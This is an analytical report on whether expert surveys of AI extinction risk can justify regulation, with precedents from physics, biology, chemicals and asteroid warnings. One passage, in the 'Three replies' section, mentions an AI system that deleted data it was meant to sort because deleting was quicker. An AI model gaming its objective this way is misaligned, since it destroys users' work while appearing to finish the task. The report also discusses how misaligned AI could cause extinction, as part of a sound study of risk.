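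Grace doubts that AI researchers who wrote 5% meant something tiny. Someone whose real guess is one in a million, and who feels obliged to write a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents wrote 10% or 50%, and they would all have to be confused too. As far as she knows, only one team has ever observed this effect, and it tested members of the public. If the effect were general, she would expect people who had thought more about the subject to have come across other rare events and lowered their figures, but they gave similar or somewhat higher ones. She accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for small fractions of a per cent, but correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

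Her arguments work well against the idea that people rounded a tiny number up to 5%, but less well against what titotal calls humility bias. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may say that there is a 5% chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, because 1% sounds overconfident. He means 5%, but only as a polite way of saying that he doesn't know. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. Some unknown share of the AI researchers' answers are probably like this. Researchers who have read and thought a great deal about the danger have less reason to answer this way, yet their answers are no lower, which is some evidence that humility bias doesn't explain everything.

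### No reference class, no theory and no track record

Even if the surveys had none of these faults and showed exactly what AI researchers think, policymakers would still have to ask why that opinion deserves any weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction by AI.

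One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, which statisticians call a *reference class*. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can learn nothing from these about the two main unknowns, whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

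A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often larger ones happen. Scientists can then use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Even plentiful data may not be enough to estimate the probability of an extreme event. titotal extends a curve that researchers had fitted to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to cover the whole human population, and gets a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude, and the curve has to extend seven more. If it bent slightly downwards, the answer could be a thousand times lower.

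The remaining way to defend a surveyed probability is to appeal to the forecasters' track record. A forecaster who has been right about many other things can ask to be believed without giving reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe it, because skill at one kind of question need not carry over to another. They also read the reasons that participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found no quantitative models of how powerful AI might lead to disaster, only speculation that anyone might offer. The middle half of the AI experts gave probabilities of extinction between 0.25% and 12%. Karger points out in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the true probability may lie outside that range.

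### Three replies

Tokson denies that human extinction caused by AI would be unlike anything in history. He divides it into three parts: someone develops AI more capable than people, its goals turn out not to match ours, and it drives a weaker species to extinction. He finds precedents for each. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system was supposed to sort data quickly, but deleting the data turned out to be quicker. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. Tokson suggests estimating the probability of each part and multiplying the estimates.

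If the three parts have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25%, each assuming that the previous part has happened, the product is 5%. If each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the product could be anything from 0.6% to 40%. Multiplying is also risky when the parts depend on each other. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. As titotal explains, the mistake was probably to treat the stages as independent, since a candidate strong enough to survive one was likely to survive the next. Tokson's method makes it easier to see where two people disagree, and his precedents are good reasons not to put any of the three parts near zero, but choosing between 10% and 60% still takes judgement.

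Molly Hickman, who worked on the 2022 tournament and later at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a tool for thinking and talking. Words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. In her example, one person gives human extinction from AI a one-in-a-million chance and another gives it 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand.

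The sceptic's numbers contradict each other. If she gives the attack a 1% chance, and extinction a one-in-a-thousand chance after it, she must give extinction at least a 1 in 100,000 chance overall, which is ten times her stated figure. Nobody could have caught the mistake if she had only called the risk negligible, so Hickman's slip rather supports her point. But a person's probabilities can all be consistent and still be badly wrong.

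Hickman also points to successful forecasts of events with no obvious precedent. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. These forecasts were impressive, but the question would be settled within about a year, and news arrived every day. Their success gives little reason to trust forecasts about the rest of the century.

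Grace replies more simply that policy always rests on some guess. A government that decides not to regulate is betting that the danger is small or the benefits are large, even if no official has written down a number. If trustworthy models don't exist, she would rather use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever happens to be in charge. That seems right, and if so, ignoring the surveys isn't neutral. But it doesn't show that the surveys can justify an expensive rule, and Grace doesn't claim that they can. She calls the answers rough estimates and would rather people respond with urgent, more careful analysis than act on the exact numbers.

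### Could a track record expose an exaggerator?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mathematically that even a long track record would not help. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who face events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. They then ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of a better score than G.

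The number of forecasts we would need to detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks depends on how we score the forecasts. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that she gave to whatever happened. The *Brier score* is a penalty equal to the squared gap between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts under the log score and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect such a forecaster.

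These huge numbers come from assuming that F and G answer different questions. Each forecaster's luck on thousands of ordinary events then outweighs the tiny advantage F gains on rare ones. If they answer the same questions, F and G give identical forecasts for 99% of them, so their luck on those cancels exactly.

The following derivation for that case is this report's own. G's lowest forecast is ε, here 0.01. If a question's true probability *p* is below ε, F forecasts *p* and G forecasts ε.

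1. If the event happens, G leads by ln(ε/*p*) under the log score. If it doesn't, F leads by about ε − *p*.
2. The event happens with probability *p*, so F's expected lead on the question is about (ε − *p*) − *p* ln(ε/*p*).
3. Averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to ε, the expected lead is ε/2 − ε/4 = ε/4. The variance of the lead is also about ε/4, the average of *p* ln²(ε/*p*).
4. After *n* such questions, F has an expected lead of *n*ε/4, with a standard deviation of √(*n*ε/4). F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so *n*ε/4 = 1.645² ≈ 2.7, and *n* ≈ 10.8/ε. With ε = 0.01, this is about 1,080 questions.
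5. If the questions cover the whole range from 0 to 1, only a fraction ε of them are below ε, so we need 10.8/ε², or about 108,000.

For the Brier score, the same steps give an expected lead of ε²/3 and a variance of ε³/3 on each rare question, so the comparison requires about 8/ε rare questions, or 8/ε² questions of all kinds.

| What the forecasters answer | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
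| Different questions of all kinds (Narayanan and Kapoor's result) | about 100,000,000 | about 1,000,000,000,000 |
| The same questions, of all kinds | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| The same questions, all about events rarer than 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |

These figures use the bell curve, which makes the number of questions needed a little too low when only five or six of a thousand rare events happen. A more exact calculation raises the 1,080 to about 1,400. A large tournament could feasibly ask a thousand or so questions, but not a hundred million.

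Larger exaggerations can be detected with fewer forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events whose real chance is one in a million. After 300 such forecasts, probably none of the events will have happened, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call the bias undetectable, especially in the case that worries them most, when a forecaster exaggerates by orders of magnitude.

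Their other objection still holds. The thousand questions would have to be about events within a few years, and skill at answering them would have to carry over to predicting human extinction. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, which found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones. The 2022 tournament offers little help. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. Karger had already told 80,000 Hours that the most and least worried thirds of participants gave much the same short-term forecasts, so the accuracy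 of those forecasts can't show which group is right about 2100.

Researchers also disagree about which way scoring biases forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the log score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to choose the high end of her range. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues the opposite, that current scoring penalizes people too little for ignoring rare disasters. Both can be true, because a forecaster who dismisses rare disasters will score slightly better than her rivals each year until a disaster happens.

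### Pooling the answers

Since nobody can identify the best forecaster, one option is to combine everyone's answers. Pooling reduces independent errors, because high and low guesses partly cancel, but it doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) presents a statistical method for pooling experts' forecasts of 166 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2013. The experts sometimes disagreed strongly up to the closing date, but the outcomes were then known, so the statisticians could measure each group's overconfidence and correct for it. Statisticians can't do this for forecasts of extinction, because they have no outcomes to compare them with.

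The choice of formula for combining experts' answers also matters a great deal. If five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5%, the mean is 15.2% and the *geometric mean of odds* is 2.4%. The last figure comes from converting each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back into a probability. An expected loss based on the mean is more than six times as large as one based on the geometric mean of odds.

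| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 5% | 15.2% | 2.4% |
| The lowest expert says one in a million instead | 5% | 15.2% | 1.0% |
| The highest expert says 90% instead | 5% | 21.2% | 3.4% |

The median describes a typical expert, and it is useful when some extreme answers may be jokes or misreadings. But it hardly depends on what the experts at either end believe, and a government worried about catastrophe has reason to care how confident the most worried expert is, and why.

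The mean suits a policymaker who thinks one of the five experts is right but has no idea which, because her probability must then be the average of theirs. In the example, the expert who said 60% accounts for 12 of the mean's 15.2 percentage points, so she should at least find out whether that expert had a reason for the estimate.

The geometric mean of odds is best if all the experts are estimating the same quantity and their errors multiply, so that one is ten times too high and another ten times too low. Guesses about rare events plausibly fit that description. But this method gives great influence to people who write tiny numbers, and the "1 in X" experiment suggests that the size of a tiny number may depend on how the question is asked. A single answer of zero also makes the pooled result zero. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 forecasters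 in the tournament had put the chance of AI extinction at exactly 0. An analyst would have to drop these answers or replace them with a small number. Replacing them with one in a million instead of one in a billion would raise the pooled odds by about a third.

None of the formulas is correct in every case. An honest user of the surveys would choose one in advance, explain why, and also report the results from the others.

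### Experts who first take a test

A mass survey gives careful and careless respondents the same weight. *Structured elicitation* is an attempt to do better with fewer people. Cruickshank (2018), in *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?*, describes expert elicitation as a way of getting probability distributions from experts, traditionally in face-to-face interviews. A distribution is more informative than a single percentage because it shows how unsure the expert is. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* credits conservation biologists with important innovations in structured elicitation and recommends that people who study threats to humanity use such techniques more widely.

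The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for testing experts' estimates. Analysts recruit a small panel and begin with test questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analysts know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The truth should fall between her low and high values about nine times in ten. If it does for only four of ten questions, she is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly in only about one in 7,000 such tests.

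Cooke also rewards precision, because an expert could otherwise pass the test by giving uselessly wide ranges. He multiplies the calibration score by a score for how narrow the ranges are, and the product becomes the expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The analysts then apply the weights to the questions they actually want answered. Cooke was one of the researchers on a 2016 structured elicitation for the World Health Organization that estimated how much various foods contribute to disease (listed in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*).

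The method depends on test questions that resemble the real one. In a study of food poisoning, analysts can ask about infections that health agencies have already counted. For extinction by AI, the nearest substitute would be questions about AI progress over the next year or two. The tournament included a question about spending on the largest AI training run by 2024. Superforecasters predicted $35 million and experts $65 million, and Karger told 80,000 Hours that he expected both figures to prove too low, with the superforecasters further off. Weights based on that question alone would favour the experts, who were more worried about extinction. But since people's short-term forecasts had so little connection with their views on risk, weights based on many such questions would probably change the pooled probability of extinction very little.

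Cooke's method is more promising for smaller questions, such as how much a given AI system helps someone trying to make a dangerous virus. Experiments can answer some of these, so analysts could find suitable test questions. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes forecasting tournaments that would score short-term questions strictly and test ways to advance the long-term debates, which tend to stall because nobody can reliably weigh the competing claims. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that this happened in the 2022 tournament, where neither side had materially changed the other's mind after four months of discussion.

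### The same probability with more or less confidence

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish between a probability and the confidence behind it. If two advisers both say 5%, a minister may still have good reason to treat their advice differently. Friedman and Zeckhauser judge confidence by how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how far new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor use this work to criticize the AI forecasts, and they seem right that the evidence is unreliable and that reasonable opinions differ widely.

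How far the estimate could change may matter most to a regulator. Suppose two products each have a stated 5% probability of catastrophe. Engineers have tested one of them thousands of times, and further tests will not change the figure. For the other, 5% is a hunch, but a year of research has a 10% chance of raising it to 41% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 1%. The average is still 5%, so the two products have the same expected loss today. But more research on the tested product would waste money, whereas research on the other could show that it needs a ban or very little regulation. A government would also have more reason to make the second product's rules easy to tighten or drop, provided that the catastrophe isn't likely to happen before the research ends.

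The AI researchers' figures are much more like a hunch than a test result. Better evidence could raise or lower them, so low confidence in them is no reason to assume the risk is smaller. That low confidence also weakens the comparison with an ordinary product such as an aircraft, because a regulator who grounds one on engineers' advice can usually ask them for the test results.

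## How governments have handled small chances of disaster before

Supporters of the product analogy often treat step 3, that government ought to regulate an ordinary product with a few per cent chance of catastrophe, as a description of what governments already do. Noetel, for example, points out that aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals each have their own regulation, and says that the public expects the same for AI. The stated odds for AI are high enough for the comparison. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the 272 experts surveyed for the 2026 study of AI risks gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing what the study defined as catastrophic harm, even if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

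No government seems to have had to decide what to do about an ordinary product with a few per cent chance of killing a large share of humanity. We can only test the claim on partly similar cases, where the feared disaster was as large, the probability was as high, or experts estimated the probability.

### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that the explosion might start a runaway nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans. They could not safely settle the question by experiment, so they relied on theory and calculation. The physicist Emil Konopinski and his colleagues concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen in the air to sustain such a reaction. They admitted a "distant probability" of the reaction spreading in a more complicated way than they had allowed for,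 and recommended further work.

The famous figure of three in a million came from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She described a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led one of the Manhattan Project's laboratories. By her account, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

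Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that anyone could have calculated this figure. Konopinski's analysis contains no probability and no results from which to derive one. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had already called ignition impossible in 1976. But Compton probably did say something of the kind, since he lived for three years after the article appeared and apparently never corrected it.

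The figure is therefore poor evidence about the physics, but better evidence of the risk one senior scientist would accept. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* multiplies it by the 2.3 billion people then alive and gets an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Compton told Buck that even Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of mankind, which suggests he thought the stakes were high on both sides. Germany had surrendered by the time of the first test, in July 1945.

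The government was building the bomb itself. A small group of scientists and officials decided in secret whether to test it, and no regulator had to approve their decision.

### Gene splicing

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but dropped the plan after other biologists persuaded him that the bacteria might escape from the laboratory. The US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee under Berg, and in 1974 the committee asked biologists everywhere to suspend certain kinds of experiment. Many disagreed with the request but complied.

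In February 1975 scientists, lawyers and officials met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They agreed that most of the work could resume under strict safety rules, but that nobody should do experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxic genes. The National Institutes of Health then made such rules a condition of its funding, and relaxed many of them over the following decades as the experiments proved mostly safe.

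Nobody estimated a probability at any stage. AI Impacts quotes Berg as later recalling that the committee members privately believed there was little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk". In 2007 he said that they had overestimated the danger but had been right to be careful, because they had no data.

This case is good evidence for the weak conclusion that a credible worry should lead to some rule, because a government agency acted on expert concern that was vaguer than any of the AI surveys, and probably milder. It's much weaker evidence for ordering an industry to stop. The biologists had paused their own work, the pause covered only some experiments, and the eventual rules applied to researchers seeking government funding. Berg and his colleagues could also offer an alternative to a ban, since a laboratory can contain a bacterium with better equipment and procedures.

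Scientists can also fail to agree on how to handle a possible danger. Since about 2005, astronomers have argued over whether it is dangerous to send messages to possible extraterrestrials. In 2007, a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that a broadly representative international body should decide whether to send them. The academy never adopted the principle, and enthusiasts have kept sending messages.

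### Particle colliders

In 1999, a year before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began operating at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, press reports suggested that it might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director asked a committee of Wit Busza and three other physicists to assess the danger. They concentrated on *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary atoms lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract atomic nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it had consumed the planet.

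Busza's committee thought that theory alone ruled this out, but it also looked for evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The committee inferred from this that the chance of disaster over RHIC's planned ten years was below 1 in 100,000 on its most cautious assumptions and below 2 in 100 billion on its least cautious ones. A second group, led by Arnon Dar and publishing through the European laboratory CERN, used the observed rate of exploding stars to set a main limit of 1 in 50 million.

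These are upper limits on the risk, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. But the physicists had presented the limits as reassuring on their own, so he asks whether anyone would go ahead if the risk were that high. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of 120 lives, and a 1 in 100,000 chance is an expected loss of 60,000. Kent is confident that the US government would never have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. The leader of CERN's panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

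Kent also found plain mistakes. Dar's group wrote that its result made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years, but a limit of 1 in 500 million per year allows a better than even chance of destruction over that time. The first version of Busza's report said that a limit of roughly 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". Busza's committee removed such remarks after Kent criticised them, and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understands it, the government had approved the experiments based partly on the first version, and Brookhaven did not seek approval again. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that the safety report said there was no reason for delay, and that a delay could have helped CERN, a rival laboratory.

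Kent accepts that the benefits of research could justify some risk, but points out that Brookhaven never made that case. It claimed that the risk was negligible, and the benefits are not evidence for that claim. Governments do accept deaths in return for benefits when they knowingly build roads on which more than 120 people will die. However, most of those people wanted to use the road, whereas few of the people a strangelet would kill had heard of RHIC.

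### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raise a more general problem with very small probabilities. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it really gives the chance *provided that the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

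The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, which makes the overall probability about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far more likely explanation than extremely bad luck.

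Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance that a scientific argument is wrong is not harsh. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every biomedical journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Dar's argument about strangelets has around 30 steps. If each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to establish.

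The RHIC argument contained a flaw that nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they could not tell from Earth's survival whether such disasters were common or rare. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The flaw turned out to be harmless, but nobody could have known that in advance.

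Independent arguments can make a safety case less likely to fail. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against the fear that CERN's new Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They argued that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If both arguments failed, cosmic rays would also have made black holes in dense stars, and any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

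Ord and colleagues admire this work but don't think it settles the question. If society would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and the whole safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. Nobody had argued for such a number, but CERN still ran the LHC. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰, and concludes that the upper limit on the LHC's risk must mostly reflect the chance that the safety assessment is wrong.

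Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything, even though no argument proves that dropping a pencil is safe. With no plausible mechanism for disaster, they say, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. Physicists had at least described how a strangelet might destroy the Earth. But this distinction depends heavily on judging which mechanisms are plausible, and people disagree about that in the case of AI.

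Advocates of AI regulation can't use this formula to raise the survey figures. The formula raises a probability when the stated number is tiny, because almost any alternative is higher. At 5% it has little effect and may lower the figure. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the reasoning behind the 5% is unsound, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is 0.1%, the overall figure falls to about 2.6%. The formula would matter much more if an AI company claimed to have shown that its system had only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe.

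### Benzene and fine particles

The bomb and RHIC were government projects, but a US agency that wants to restrict private companies may first have to meet a legal test. The best-known test comes from a case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia.

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Its policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. OSHA had evidence of leukaemia at exposures well above ten parts per million, but did not estimate how many deaths the new limit would prevent. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck the limit down. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA must first show that workers face a "significant risk"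 that the rule would reduce.

Stevens explained "significant" with two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, nobody could call the risk significant. If regularly breathing petrol fumes containing benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant and act to reduce it. These probabilities differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them to draw the line. He let OSHA make cautious assumptions without scientific certainty, as long as reputable scientific opinion supported them. OSHA later quantified the risk and reissued its benzene limit of one part per million in 1987.

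A 5% chance of death is 50 times Stevens's example of a significant risk, so the AI figures would be large enough, but the evidence for them would be a problem. It's hard to imagine OSHA satisfying the Court with a questionnaire in which chemists wrote down percentages without giving reasons. Still, the Court was interpreting one statute about workplaces, and Congress could tell an agency to act on weaker evidence.

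The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used expert judgement in a more disciplined way for its 2006 review of the limits on fine particles, a form of air pollution that comes largely from burning fuel. Consultants asked 12 leading specialists how much the annual death rate among American adults would fall if long-term exposure dropped by one microgram per cubic metre. Each expert gave a range of values with probabilities, and explained how they had weighed the studies and how sure they were that the particles were causing the deaths.

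EPA reported each expert's answers separately instead of weighting them by test scores, as Cooke's method would have done. Depending on the expert, the revised standard would prevent between about 1,200 and 13,000 deaths in 2020, and EPA published the estimates despite this tenfold disagreement. However, the law doesn't let EPA consider costs when it sets these standards, so the experts' answers informed its estimate of the benefits but did not determine the limit.

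In this case, a government made serious use of specialists' stated probabilities, which gives some support to step 2. But the specialists were interpreting studies that had followed hundreds of thousands of people for years. They disagreed about what the deaths in those studies showed, whereas AI researchers have no catastrophes to study.

### An asteroid with a 3% chance of impact

Asteroid 2024 YR4 is probably the best precedent for a probability as high as those in the AI surveys. Astronomers first reported it on 27 December 2024, and within weeks they calculated that it had more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032.

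Space agencies had agreed years earlier on what to do. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*, by an international advisory group of space agencies, gives three thresholds, which the group accepted in 2017:

| Response | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomers warn governments | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
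| Governments start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Space agencies start planning possible missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The group chose a 1% threshold for warnings as a compromise between alarming people too often and telling them too late. The threshold for preparations on the ground is 10%, because below that the likely strip of impact isn't clear enough for emergency planners to use. The threshold for missions is lower than for ground preparations because a spacecraft may need decades of notice.

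On 29 January 2025, the astronomers' warning network issued an official notice that an asteroid had a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth, after three centres had independently calculated that the chance was above 1%. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, this was the first asteroid to trigger a formal notice to all UN member states. The space agencies met a week later. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that they thought it too early to act and decided to keep watching the asteroid.

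The probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Dark Skies Bring New Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4, Lower Impact Probability* (2025). The next day it fell to 1.5%. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* later put it at 0.004%. Such a rise and fall is normal. As astronomers narrow down where an asteroid could be, the Earth takes up a growing share of the possible positions, until a further observation leaves the Earth outside that range.

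Governments therefore do treat a chance of 1% to 3% as a reason to act, and they did so for a much smaller disaster than the AI surveys describe. The asteroid was 40 to 90 metres wide, and an asteroid that size could severely damage a local region, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. But governments only issued a warning and made more observations, which cost little and didn't force any company to give up a product. Everyone involved also knew that better telescope data would settle the question long before 2032, but no known observation would move an AI estimate from 3% to 0.004% in a few weeks.

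### Aeroplanes, rockets and "4,000 times"

Advocates of AI regulation more often point to transport. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that American aviation has had about one fatal accident per 20 million flight hours over the last two decades, and that NASA allows at most a 1 in 270 chance that a crewed launch will kill its crew. The book's supporters contrast these figures with the higher odds that AI companies accept for people who never volunteered.

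NASA, however, accepts a 1 in 270 risk when the only people in danger are a few volunteers. That is 0.37%, almost exactly the 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI that the median superforecaster gave in 2022. Aviation's limit of one in a billion flight hours is many orders of magnitude stricter. How much risk government tolerates depends heavily on who bears it, whether they chose it and what they get in return.

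Noetel found that 94% of the Australians he surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He says that forecasters consider it at least 4,000 times riskier, and AI experts 30,000 times riskier. He puts the risk of death in aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight, and the number of deaths at about 150 a year. These two figures are consistent, since ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* counts about 5 billion passengers in 2025, and 150 deaths among them would be 1 in 33 million.

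Noetel's article doesn't show how he gets from a 2% or 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 to those multiples. But we can get fairly close to both with the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament if we assume that extinction kills 8 billion people and a catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth as many, and spread the expected deaths over 75 years.

| Step | Superforecasters | AI experts |
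|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a catastrophe short of extinction | 1.75% | 9% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 44 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 592,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of 150 air deaths a year | About 3,900 | About 27,700 |

If this is what Noetel did, about two-thirds of the 4,000 comes from the superforecasters' estimate of extinction, which his article doesn't mention. Using only the catastrophe figure, and assuming a tenth of humanity dies, would give a multiple of about 1,500. The multiple also depends on the year chosen for air deaths. AIN's *ICAO Flags Safety Risks as Traffic Sets Record* (2025) reports 296 in 2024 and 72 in 2023, which would change the multiple to about 2,000 or 8,200 respectively. Even 1,500 is a huge gap, so AI still compares badly with aviation if the forecasts are roughly right.

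### One in a million for each person, or for everyone at once

Noetel's ratio equates 600,000 separate deaths a year with a small yearly chance that hundreds of millions of people or more will die. Most safety standards concern risks to individuals, so they may not apply to a risk that everyone shares.

Suppose a food additive gives each of 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. About 8,000 people will die, almost certainly between 7,700 and 8,300. Now suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Almost certainly nobody will die, but the expected loss is again 8,000 lives. Each person's own risk is the same in both cases, so someone who thinks only of her own safety has no reason to prefer one to the other. This is partly why a tiny risk of global catastrophe can seem unimportant. Kent notes that an American's yearly chance of dying in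 a shark attack, which few people worry about, is about as high as Dar's limit for RHIC.

The two cases are very different for a government because doctors can count the deaths from the additive, and officials can then ban it and compensate the families. The experiment would cause no earlier deaths to warn officials, and if it goes wrong, it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Kent argues from ordinary risk aversion that a small chance of killing a great many people is at least as bad as killing the expected number for certain.

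Kent derives a limit on catastrophic risk from an existing safety standard. British guidance on nuclear waste aimed to keep the risk of serious harm below one in a million per year for the few people most exposed. A typical accident of that kind might kill about five people. If society won't accept a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing five people, it should not accept more than about a one-in-10¹⁵ yearly chance of killing six billion, because the expected number of deaths is roughly the same. If future generations count as well, Kent's limit falls to about one in 10²².

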